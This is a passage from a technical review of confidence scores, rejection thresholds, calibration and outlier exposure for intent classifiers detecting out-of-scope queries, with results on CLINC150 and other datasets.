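| e, unseen | 0.55 | 0.68 | 18 |
| f, unseen | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60 |

Before the assistant learns the new commands, an MSP threshold of 0.8 accepts the three known queries (a, b and c) and rejects the three unseen ones. Afterwards, the same threshold accepts only a and d. Lowering it to 0.7 helps, because the assistant then accepts b without accepting another unseen query. Lowering it to 0.6 adds c, but also the unseen query e. Query d is unseen but has the highest MSP, so no threshold can reject it without rejecting every other query.

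The six queries form nine pairs of one known and one unseen query. MSP orders all nine correctly before the change and five afterwards, so its AUROC falls from 100% to 56%. Moving the threshold does not change the order within any pair. The Mahalanobis score orders eight of the nine correctly, an AUROC of 89%.

Refitting the threshold did not improve AUROC on any of the five datasets, and could not have, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. A new threshold can still help if the old one rejects too many genuine requests.

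The argument assumes a single threshold for all inputs. Using separate thresholds for different predicted intents can change which queries are accepted first, much like subtracting a different number from each intent's scores. If the classifier labels d as a new command and a, b and c as original intents, thresholds of 0.97 for new commands and 0.6 for original intents reject d and accept the other three. But a threshold of 0.97 would probably also reject many genuine uses of the new commands, and five training examples per command leave little data for choosing a better one.

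### Replacing the score

The successful fix replaced MSP with the Mahalanobis score, without further training, and still let the classifier choose the label. Prajapati and Pushp passed the original and new training sentences through the adapted encoder and computed the score from the resulting features, using shrinkage.

The table shows AUROC after the assistant learned the new intents. The last column shows how far the Mahalanobis score's own AUROC had fallen.

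| Dataset | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Fall in Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 88.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% | 0.4 points |
| BANKING77 | 80.6% | 80.1% | 87.8% | 2.7 points |
| HWU64 | 76.9% | 78.6% | 86.8% | 2.3 points |
| SNIPS | 68.7% | 84.1% | 87.4% | 9.1 points |
| MASSIVE | 78.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 2.7 points |

The energy score beat MSP on four datasets, including by 15 points on SNIPS. This would be expected if new intents had acquired high logits for unseen queries. The Mahalanobis score beat both on every dataset. Its lead over energy was smallest on SNIPS, at 3.3 points, and its AUROC also fell the most there.

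Adding the falls back to the final figures implies that the Mahalanobis score was already one to three points ahead of MSP before the assistant learned anything new. This fits the lead of 1 to 5 points that Podolskiy and colleagues found on fine-tuned encoders with large training sets. The rest of the final lead arose because the Mahalanobis score fell at most about half as much as MSP on every dataset, so much of the decline in the first table reflects the choice of score.

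Prajapati and Pushp also combined the Mahalanobis score with a constraint that keeps the adapter away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. The constraint added at most 0.7 points and did not reliably improve on ordinary adaptation when used alone. They used the combined version for their statistical comparison with MSP.

On CLINC150, SNIPS and MASSIVE, the confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap. On BANKING77 and HWU64 they overlap very slightly, though the combined version was ahead by 8 and 10 points respectively. If the intervals were calculated with the multiplier for five seeds, they would overlap on SNIPS too. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so comparing the methods seed by seed would be a better test.

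The intervals also overlapped when the assistant had only one example of each new command. Averaged over the five datasets, AUROC was 82.6% with MSP and 87.3% with the combined method. MSP averaged only 78.7% with five examples, so training on one example may have lowered AUROC less than training on five. This could be because ten passes over fewer sentences involve fewer training steps, but the one-shot results varied much more between runs.

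The combined method had a clear advantage with ten examples per command, with other adapter sizes, and with MiniLM, a second small encoder. Prajapati and Pushp count eight successes in nine conditions, but they count their default settings three times, so the method succeeded in six of seven distinct conditions.

### A covariance from thousands of earlier sentences

These results appear to contradict the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which the Mahalanobis score did much worse than MSP with five examples per class. The difference probably comes from the data used to estimate the covariance matrix. In those experiments every known class had five examples, so 19 banking intents provided 95 vectors, each with 768 dimensions.

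The voice assistant has only five examples of each new command. Larson and colleagues' CLINC150 dataset has 100 training queries per intent, so the 145 original intents supply about 14,500 vectors and the five new ones add 25. The covariance matrix therefore depends almost entirely on the original intents, and the five examples of a new command are needed only to estimate that command's mean.

This explanation is an inference from the two designs, which also differ in other ways, including the use of shrinkage and an encoder already trained on thousands of sentences from the same dataset. The strongest support comes from Talur and colleagues, who kept a five-shot network fixed and found that the score improved greatly when they estimated the covariance from more sentences.

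A mean based on five examples is still imprecise. If the features were normally distributed and the covariance exactly right, the average squared distance from a genuine query to the estimated mean of its own class would be

768 × (1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of examples behind the mean. This is 776 for an original intent with 100 examples and 922 for a new command with five. The standard deviation of these distances would be only about 40 to 50, so a threshold that suited the original intents could reject most genuine uses of the new commands. Real features are not normally distributed, and the effect may be much weaker. However, an overall AUROC on CLINC150 would hardly reveal it, because only five of the 150 known intents are new.

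A large pool does not guarantee good rejection either. SNIPS has about 1,870 training sentences per intent, yet the Mahalanobis AUROC fell by nine points there. The encoder also matters. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that the score's performance depended strongly on the representation across a range of vision models, so results from two small text encoders may not carry over to others.

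### What the device has to keep

For the CLINC150 assistant, the inverse covariance matrix and the class means take up 2.67 MiB. Computing the score took 2.2 milliseconds per query on one processor core, about 1,500 times as long as MSP but still too short for a user to notice.

A simpler covariance matrix would need less storage. Talur and colleagues tested a version that keeps only each feature's variance and ignores how features vary together, so it stores 768 numbers instead of 589,824. With five examples per class, its AUROC was within about half a point of the shrinkage version's on all four of their datasets.

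The larger practical burden is keeping the original training sentences. Adaptation changes the encoder's features, so the device has to run them all through the encoder again to update the means and covariance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) consider such distance scores inapplicable when a system cannot keep its earlier data, for example because of privacy or limited memory.

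Udayangani and colleagues instead multiply MSP by the input's similarity to a few vectors learned for each batch of classes. On bird photographs, this raised AUROC only from 78.8% to 79.1% with an ordinary linear classifier. AUROC reached 84.4% when they also redesigned the classifier to respond more narrowly to older classes. These experiments used a different kind of adaptation, but they suggest that a small addition to MSP is a weak substitute for the earlier data.

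Another option is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights intact. A device could switch the adapter off when computing the Mahalanobis score, so the stored means and covariance for the original intents would remain valid, but each query would have to pass through the encoder twice. None of the configurations that Prajapati and Pushp compared switches the adapter off for scoring.

### The shrinking margin

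Prajapati and Pushp attribute the damage that remains under the Mahalanobis score to a smaller margin around the known intents. They define the margin as the distance from unseen queries to the known class means, minus the typical distance within a class. Across all 25 combinations of dataset and seed, MSP's AUROC tended to fall more when the margin shrank more (rank correlation 0.61).

Within individual datasets, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.60 and was never statistically significant, but five seeds are enough to detect only a very strong relationship. The pooled correlation is also weak evidence because it mostly reflects differences between datasets. SNIPS, which had both the largest loss of margin and the largest fall in AUROC, differs from the other datasets in many ways.

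CLINC150 fits the explanation poorly. Its margin shrank more than BANKING77's (2,064 versus 466), but its Mahalanobis AUROC fell less (0.4 points versus 2.7). These margins depend on each dataset's covariance matrix, so comparing them across datasets may mean little.

False acceptances are concentrated on the new intents, and Prajapati and Pushp treat this as independent evidence for the margin explanation. But inflated logits for those intents would produce the same concentration even if the margin had not changed.

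### Errors on the original commands

The paper's claim that adaptation preserved in-scope accuracy applies only to the newly taught intents. Accuracy on the original intents fell by 8 to 31 points, depending on the dataset. With the combined repair, this loss was smaller on three datasets and larger on two.

Lost accuracy on the original commands could matter more to the assistant's owner than the change in rejection. If nine in ten requests use those commands, a 20-point fall in accuracy on them adds 18 wrong labels per 100 requests before any rejection. AUROC for unseen classes does not measure these errors, such as labeling a request for an original command as "movie night".

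A device that keeps the original sentences for the Mahalanobis score could also train on some of them when it learns new commands. Those sentences would push the original intents' logits back up, which would probably reduce the forgetting. However, Miao and colleagues tested image classifiers that also had stored examples of old classes, and those classifiers still favoured the new ones.

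## Thresholds set on known classes: automated decision gates in 2026

A new threshold could not fix the voice assistant because it scored some queries from unseen classes higher than queries from known ones. A system that ranks queries well still needs a threshold, and developers usually set it using known-class examples, the only labelled texts they have. Experiments from 2026 show that such a threshold can work as intended on the known classes and still accept almost a third of the queries from outside them.

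### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the queries to which it gives an MSP of about 0.8, for example, it should label about 80% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups test queries by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of queries) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

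Suppose half the queries have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other half have 70% and 50%. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 percentage points.

A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every query a confidence of 0.7 has no calibration error, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration on known classes also does not guarantee calibration on unseen ones. Every label the classifier can assign to an unseen-class query is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

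Developers usually improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. A temperature above one lowers the classifier's confidence. For the zip-code question, with logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1, a temperature of 2 reduces the MSP from 0.85 to 0.61.

The developer does not need the logits to do this. Rafe and Das (2026) prove in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that changing the temperature from T to T′ is the same as raising each probability to the power T/T′ and dividing by the sum of the results. At temperature T, the probability of class i is exp(vᵢ/T)/Z, where vᵢ is the logit for class i and Z is the sum of exp(vⱼ/T) over all classes j. Raising this probability to the power T/T′ gives exp(vᵢ/T′)/Z^(T/T′). The denominator is the same for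 every class, so it cancels in the division.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, expect temperature scaling to improve calibration without affecting how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. This holds exactly only for two classes. With more, rescaling the logits can change the order of MSP scores, and their five datasets have between 3 and 151 classes. In their results, averaged over nine language models, the better-calibrated of two scores was worse at detecting errors. Confidence stated on a five-point verbal scale after the answer had a calibration error of 15.0% and an AUROC of 63.6%, while the total likelihood of the label's tokens had a calibration error of 22.3% and an AUROC of 76.4%. These AUROCs compare right with wrong answers, so they do not measure the detection of unseen classes.

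### Choosing a threshold from known examples

One common rule fixes the fraction of known-class queries that the system may reject. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes how to accept a fraction c of inputs by setting the threshold at the (1 − c) × 100th percentile of confidence on held-out data. With 1,000 held-out queries and a rejection target of 5%, the threshold is just above the 50th lowest score.

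Another rule fixes the risk, which is the share of accepted queries that have the wrong label. The developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 5% on held-out queries. This rule needs correct labels as well as scores, and it gives a very different threshold if the classifier makes few mistakes.

Both rules suffer from sampling error. If the true rejection rate at some threshold is r, the rate measured on n held-out queries has a standard error of

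√(r(1 − r)/n).

At r = 5%, this is 3.1 points with 50 queries and 0.7 points with 1,000. If a developer used only 50 queries to set a threshold meant to reject 5% of a bank's genuine requests, it could therefore easily reject 2% or 8%. The threshold would depend on the two or three lowest scores, so one oddly worded query could move it a long way.

A few-shot developer may not even have 50 held-out queries. With five examples for each of 19 intents, setting aside one per intent gives 19 held-out queries and a standard error of 5 points, as large as the target. It also removes a fifth of the training data. Reusing the training sentences to set the threshold doesn't work either, because the classifier has fitted them and will score them higher than new queries.

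The risk rule is also biased because it picks the lowest threshold that passes. This favours thresholds that passed by luck, so risk tends to be somewhat higher on new queries than on the held-out ones.

### A gate with 150 intents

Rafe and Das studied what they call automated decision gates. In such a gate, a program has a model choose one of several listed options, acts on the choice if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or another model. Several of the models they tested are of a new type that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Jev, a commercial model hosted by TypeSafe AI, introduced this interface. Kev-9B and decider-2b are open models with similar interfaces.

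They also tested ordinary language models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. They either read the probabilities from the model's written reply or calculated how likely the model was to write each option's identifier.

The intent test used 600 known-class queries from CLINC150, four for each of the 150 intents, and 200 out-of-scope queries. At run time the models were given the intent names but no labelled examples, so this was not a k-shot test. decider-2b had already been trained on CLINC150's training queries, which include far more than a few examples. It is unclear whether Jev had been too, because TypeSafe AI has not released its training data. The thresholds were set using hundreds of labelled queries, many more than a few-shot developer would have.

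For each model, Rafe and Das chose the threshold that accepted the most known-class queries while keeping the risk on them at or below 5%. They chose it on one part of the data and applied it to another.

| Model | Accuracy on known queries, no rejection | Known queries accepted | Risk on those | Out-of-scope queries accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 85.0% | 61% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 93.3% |
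| decider-2b | 86.0% | 77% | 5.9% | 15.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, likelihood | 91.2% | 87% | 5.2% | 16.5% | 93.2% |
| Jev | 91.3% | 92% | 4.7% | 31.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 94.2% | 95% | 5.1% | 33.0% | 92.5% |

Jev met its target on known classes but accepted 31% of out-of-scope queries. Its AUROC for separating known-class from out-of-scope queries was 92.1%, about the same as Kev-9B's, so poor ranking does not explain the result. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% of out-of-scope queries but rejected 39% of known-class queries.

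*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a task with two known answers. Jev had an AUROC of 98.2% for detecting prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of them. That threshold was too high, the opposite of the problem on CLINC150, where Jev's threshold was too low to reject out-of-scope queries.

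### Better accuracy, lower threshold

In the table, the models with higher accuracy on known queries accepted more out-of-scope ones. The risk rule makes this likely because it rejects queries only to remove mistakes on known classes, and an accurate classifier makes few. Gemma-4-31B mislabelled 5.8% of the known queries, so a very low threshold was enough to bring its risk close to 5%.

A classifier that Rafe and Das trained on the full CLINC150 training set is an extreme case of this. Its accuracy was 95.3% and its AUROC for out-of-scope queries was 98.9%, the best in the study. But its risk was already below 5% with nothing rejected, so the rule permits a threshold of zero, which accepts every out-of-scope query. Fixing the rejection rate on known queries instead would probably work much better for this classifier, because that would give a useful threshold however few mistakes it makes.

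Kev-9B's threshold was also strict because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. If every right answer had scored above every wrong one, the model could have accepted about 89% of known queries at a 5% risk (0.85/0.95), but it accepted only 61%. As a side effect, the strict threshold rejected out-of-scope queries.

Even with 600 known queries, the choice of threshold was noisy. Rafe and Das resampled the data 1,000 times and chose the threshold again each time. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate was 14% to 50% for Jev and 8% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B. If Jev's threshold had been fixed, 200 out-of-scope queries would have given an interval of roughly 25% to 37%. Most of the uncertainty about false acceptance therefore comes from the threshold, and a few-shot developer would have even less data to set it.

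### Flattened and saturated probabilities

Kev-9B has a built-in temperature of 2.30, which its developer chose using tasks with few options. On CLINC150, with 150 options, this temperature raised the calibration error from 5.1% to 37.7%.

The number of options matters because each of them takes some of the probability. Suppose the largest logit leads all the others by 8.

| Number of options | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 2.3 |
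|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The temperature makes the model a little less confident with five options, but with 150 it leaves the top option with less than a fifth of the probability, even though the lead is the same. A bank that kept a threshold of 0.9 while extending its assistant from five intents to 150 would reject almost every query. Fitting one new temperature on held-out CLINC150 queries reduced Kev-9B's calibration error to 4.6%.

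Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem when Rafe and Das used the likelihood of its option identifiers. It gave the top option a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of the intent decisions. Because it was right 94% of the time, its calibration error was only 5.8%, which hardly reveals the problem. With the threshold set for a 5% risk on known classes, it accepted 65.5% of out-of-scope queries, about twice as many as with its stated probabilities.

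The decision probabilities all lie near one, but they had an AUROC of 90.2% for out-of-scope queries, so the tiny differences between them evidently contain information. Rafe and Das therefore go slightly too far when they say that no threshold can separate such decisions. A developer would need a very fine threshold, however, and rounding to two decimals, as Jev does with its own probabilities, would erase most of the differences.

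### The price of a guaranteed risk

A threshold that meets a 5% risk target on held-out queries may miss it on new ones. Rafe and Das therefore also used Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure that controls the chance of this. They fixed 50 candidate thresholds before looking at the data. For each candidate, the procedure tests whether the accepted held-out queries contain so few mistakes that a true risk above 5% would be very unlikely. The system then uses the lowest threshold that passes.

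They set the overall chance of a false guarantee at 10%. Because any of the 50 candidate thresholds could pass by luck, each test must meet a stricter limit of 0.10/50 = 0.002. If the true risk were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no mistakes among n accepted queries would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.002 at n = 122. A threshold therefore needs at least 122 accepted held-out queries, even if the classifier gets every one right. Five examples for each of 19 intents would provide only 95 sentences, which is too few.

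The guarantee cost a lot of coverage in the larger test too.

| Model | Known queries accepted, ordinary threshold | Known queries accepted, guaranteed threshold | Actual risk, guaranteed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93% | 52.8% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 95% | 50.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, likelihood | 85% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| decider-2b | 76% | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| Kev-9B | 61% | 0% | – |

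Jev's actual risk was 0.9%, far below the guaranteed limit of 5%, so the threshold was much stricter than necessary on these queries. Gemma-4-31B had zero coverage, probably because the 50 candidate thresholds were too coarsely spaced to separate its saturated probabilities.

The guarantee applies only to new queries that resemble the held-out ones, which all belonged to known classes, so it does not limit the risk once out-of-scope queries arrive. A higher threshold would presumably accept fewer out-of-scope queries, but Rafe and Das do not report how many.

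### An explicit "none" option

Passing doubtful queries to a stronger model does not help reject unseen classes if that model must also choose a known intent. Rafe and Das tested this approach using this-that-model-1.0, a small model adapted from decider-2b, which passed a quarter of the known queries to Jev. Together, the models reached 92.7% accuracy on known queries, but neither could reject a query, so they assigned a known intent to every out-of-scope query.

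A simple alternative is to add "out of scope" to the list of options. Softmax can then assign probability to that option instead of dividing all of it among the known classes. Rafe and Das repeated the test with this option, rejecting a query if the model predicted "out of scope" or if its confidence was below a newly chosen threshold.

| Model | Out-of-scope queries given the option | Known queries given the option | False acceptance without the option | False acceptance with it |
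|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 58.5% | 0.3% | 31.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 71.5% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, likelihood | 71.5% | 0.5% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, likelihood | 86.0% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Kev-9B | 84.0% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| decider-2b | 13.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 14.0% |

Jev's false acceptance fell with almost no drop in its acceptance of known queries, which was still 92.5%. The improvement was largest for Gemma-4-31B, whose probabilities were saturated, perhaps because choosing an option does not require a finely set threshold.

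The option helps only if the model uses it, and decider-2b chose it for just 13% of out-of-scope queries. Its training on CLINC150 may have taught it to prefer one of the intents, much as fine-tuning suppressed "None of these" in Singh and Yannakoudakis's experiments. Kev-9B used the option often, but its threshold was already so strict that the option could hardly reduce false acceptance further.

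Deußer and colleagues gave Jev the same kind of option on the full CLINC150 test set of 5,500 queries. Jev caught 77.6% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.5% in the test by Rafe and Das. Rafe and Das suggest that the wording of the option or the share of out-of-scope queries might explain the difference. The share is an unlikely explanation, because Jev answers each query separately and recall does not depend on how many other queries are out of scope. Sampling error on 200 queries is only about 3.5 points, so the wording is the more plausible cause. Jev also chose the option slightly more often for known queries in the larger test. The published precision of 94.1% implies that it did so for about 1.1% of them.

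A prompted language model can use an out-of-scope option better than a classifier trained with one. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 15,000 known-class queries and 250 out-of-scope ones. Haiku was given the list of CLINC150 intents plus "oos", with no examples.

| Model | Accuracy on known queries | Recall on out-of-scope queries | F1 on out-of-scope queries |
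|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

Part of the difference in recall comes from how readily each model rejects queries. Recall and F1 imply that Claude Haiku wrongly rejected about 3.5% of known queries and RoBERTa about 0.2%. RoBERTa labelled a query "oos" only when that was its most probable class, so a lower threshold on the "oos" probability might have caught more out-of-scope queries while wrongly rejecting few additional known ones.

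### Adding unseen queries to the risk

If a bank sets its gate to a 5% risk, the actual share of wrong answers depends on how many unseen-class queries arrive, though the bank would probably expect about one in twenty. Let p be the fraction of all queries that come from unseen classes, c the fraction of known-class queries the system accepts, r the risk among those, and f the false acceptance rate.

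The accepted queries, as fractions of all traffic, are (1 − p)c from known classes and pf from unseen ones. The system labels a fraction r of the first group wrongly and all of the second, so

overall risk = [(1 − p)·c·r + p·f] / [(1 − p)·c + p·f].

For Jev with p = 20%, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.047 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.097 and the denominator is 0.736 + 0.062 = 0.798, so the overall risk is 12%. The same calculation for Kev-9B gives about 6%.

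The table extends this to other values of p. Its percentages are calculated from the rates Rafe and Das published, not measured, and the row with the extra option assumes a known-class risk of exactly 5%.

| Model | 5% of queries unseen | 20% unseen | 50% unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4% | 12.1% | 28.7% |
| Jev with an out-of-scope option | 6.0% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| Kev-9B | 5.2% | 5.7% | 7.4% |

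Kev-9B has a lower risk than Jev but rejects more genuine requests. With 1,000 queries, 200 of them unseen, Jev would give about 97 wrong answers and reject 64 genuine requests, while Kev-9B would give about 28 wrong answers and reject 312 genuine requests. Kev-9B would therefore reject about 3.6 more genuine requests for each wrong answer it avoids. Larson and colleagues consider a wrong answer worse than a needless rejection, but a bank would have to decide whether it is about 3.6 times worse.

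Rearranging the formula gives the highest false acceptance rate that keeps the overall risk at or below a target R:

f ≤ (1 − p)·c·(R − r) / [p·(1 − R)].

If the known-class risk r equals R, the right side is zero and the system cannot accept any unseen queries. A bank that wants an overall risk of 5% must therefore aim for a risk below 5% on known classes. If 20% of queries are unseen and the system accepts 85% of known queries with a risk of 3%, f can be at most 7%. Checking whether a system meets this limit requires some unseen queries, so Rafe and Das recommend either a validated out-of-scope option or a second threshold chosen with out-of-scope examples.

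### When nobody knows how many queries are unseen

The formula needs a value for p, which developers rarely know and so must assume. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by including β, the prior probability that an input belongs to an unseen class. The model then uses Bayes' rule to combine β with how typical the input's features are of known and unseen classes.

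Suppose a query's features are four times as common among known-class queries as among unseen ones. If a share β of all queries comes from unseen classes, the probability that this query does is β/(β + 4(1 − β)). This is 1.3% if β is 5%, 5.9% if β is 20%, and 20% if β is 50%. A bank that wanted to reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being unseen would accept the same query in the first two cases and reject it in the third.

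The calculation also needs a distribution for unseen inputs. Erlygin and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of these inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. This assumption can be used without examples of unseen inputs, but it poorly describes an unseen intent such as "bill due", whose queries would lie close to those of "bill balance".

Their method leaves the decision to accept or reject a query unchanged and estimates how likely that decision is to be wrong. For an accepted query, it sums the probabilities of an unseen class and of every known class except the chosen one. For a rejected query, it uses the probability that the query belongs to a known class. It also adds a penalty for rejections that may be due to garbled or ambiguous input, and uses validation data to weight these terms. A bank could send the least certain acceptances and rejections to an employee.

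Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, also count wrongly rejected known queries among the errors that a score should predict. They evaluated an earlier method by how much the system's results improve as the system discards its least certain decisions, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect. On CLINC150 the method scored 0.73, compared with 0.52 for a score based only on how ambiguous the text is. But the method needs labelled examples of the system's own errors to fit its final step. On a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, they compared pairs of one incorrect and one correct decision, and the method's underlying score, before correction, ranked 81% of the pairs in the wrong order.

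Even if a developer knows the class frequencies at the start, they can change. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. If a model gave a message a 30% probability of being a complaint under the old frequencies, Bayes' rule raises this to 72% under the new ones:

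0.30 × (0.4/0.1) / [0.30 × (0.4/0.1) + 0.70 × (0.6/0.9)] = 0.72.

The new frequencies can be estimated without labels. The procedure starts from the model's average probabilities on earlier data, adjusts each new prediction in this way, averages the adjusted predictions to re-estimate the frequencies, and repeats. For Jev, it reduced the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where the error was highest. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much more.

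These experiments do not test unseen classes, because every text had its correct label among the options. The adjustment multiplies the probability of each listed option, so it cannot give any probability to an unlisted class. If the list included an "out of scope" option, the adjustment might track a rising share of out-of-scope queries, but none of these studies tried this. The adjustment also assumes that only the frequency of each class changes, not the kinds of text in it. That is plausible for complaints, but a sudden rise in out-of-scope queries may well come from a subject that customers have never asked about.

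## Outlier exposure: ordinary text, other tasks and generated classes

A threshold can only use a classifier's existing ranking of its inputs. Outlier exposure is meant to improve that ranking by training the classifier to give low confidence to extra texts that belong to no known class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed it as an addition to existing scores such as MSP. The developer needs no examples of the unseen classes, because any large collection of text can supply the outliers, but the results depend heavily on which collection is used.

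### A uniform target for outliers

The classifier minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over known examples + λ · average of H(U, p(x′)) over outliers.

For a known example x with correct class y, this is the usual cross-entropy. For an outlier x′, the target U gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K, and

H(U, p) = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K).

This term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The weight λ balances the two aims, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 1 for text.

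Suppose there are two known classes, and the classifier gives logits of (2, 0) to both a known example of class 1 and an outlier, so both have an MSP of 0.88. The gradient on each logit is the class's probability minus its target. The targets are (1, 0) for the known example and (1/2, 1/2) for the outlier. Training moves the logits in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the table shows a step of size one.

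| Example | Gradient | Logits after the step | MSP after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class 1 | −0.12, 0.12 | 2.12, −0.12 | 0.90 |
| Outlier | 0.38, −0.38 | 1.62, 0.38 | 0.78 |

In a real network the step changes weights that all inputs share, so texts with similar features move together. Where known examples and outliers overlap, the two pulls compete. With unlimited data, the best the classifier can do is

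pᵢ(x) = [P_in(i|x) + λr/K] / (1 + λr),

where r is the density of x among the outliers divided by its density among known-class inputs. If x never occurs among the outliers, r is zero and the classifier's output is the same as without them. The term λr/K is equal for every class, so the predicted class never changes. Any loss of accuracy on known classes therefore comes from limited data or an imperfect network.

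This formula shows when outliers would repair the counterexample of Narasimhan and colleagues, in which MSP ranks input A above B although A almost certainly comes from the unseen class. If the outliers come from that very class and λ matches how common it is, the formula becomes

pᵢ(x) = P(i|x) + P(u|x)/K.

The table applies it to the three inputs of the counterexample. The last column assumes 17 more known classes that are practically impossible for these inputs.

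| Input | Probability that the label is right | MSP without outliers | MSP with outliers, 2 known classes | MSP with outliers, 19 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.530 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.90 |

A and B still score about the same when there are two known classes, because MSP cannot fall below one half. With 19 known classes, MSP is almost exactly the probability that the label is right, which a bank needs to reject both kinds of wrong answer. But a developer has no texts from the unseen class and must find a substitute for them.

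### Wikipedia sentences as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers for their text classifiers. They trained small recurrent networks on newsgroup posts about 20 subjects, questions of 50 types from the TREC collection, and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They tested each classifier on ten sets of texts from other sources, including emails, image captions and restaurant reviews.

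| Known texts | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MSP after outlier exposure | Known texts rejected to catch 90% of outliers, MSP | The same after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC questions | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The tests had one outlier for every five known texts. On the newsgroup posts, a system that accepted only 10% of the outliers could therefore raise its coverage from 50% to 81%.

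These networks are long outdated, and they trained on thousands of labelled texts. The tests were also easy in one respect, because every outlier came from a different dataset rather than from a held-out class of the same dataset.

The film-review results have a further problem, because three of the ten test sets also consisted of reviews: IMDB film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and a collection of product reviews. A reader could call most of them positive or negative. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting these reviews as outliers from 54–58% to 86–93%. This counts as a success in the table, but it is a failure for anyone who wants reviews labelled, since the film-review classifier of Arora and colleagues labelled Yelp reviews as accurately as its own test set.

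The choice of outlier corpus made little difference on the film reviews, where AUROC was 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg and 89.3% with Wikipedia text. It mattered more that the outliers resembled the known texts. Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia text to achieve this, and found that without this step a network could use some easy cue to tell which corpus a text came from.

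### Out-of-scope queries as a 151st class

A bank could instead pay people to write queries that its assistant should reject. Larson and colleagues did this for CLINC150 and trained classifiers with "out of scope" as an extra class, rather than with a uniform target. They also tried a two-stage system that first decides whether a query is in scope and, if it is, chooses an intent. The table gives their results for BERT.

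| Method | Outliers in training | Accuracy on in-scope queries | Recall on out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on MSP | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| 151st class | 100 written queries | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st class | 250 written queries | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Two stages, 1,000 in-scope queries in the first | 250 written queries | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, all in-scope queries | 250 written queries and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

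With 100 written queries, training on outliers did worse than a simple threshold. The comparison slightly favours the threshold, because Larson and colleagues tuned it on another 100 out-of-scope queries, while the 151st, out-of-scope class had to score higher than all 150 intents for a query to be rejected. That class had as many training queries as each ordinary intent, although it covers a far wider range of requests. With 250 queries, its recall rose by 19 points and exceeded the threshold's.

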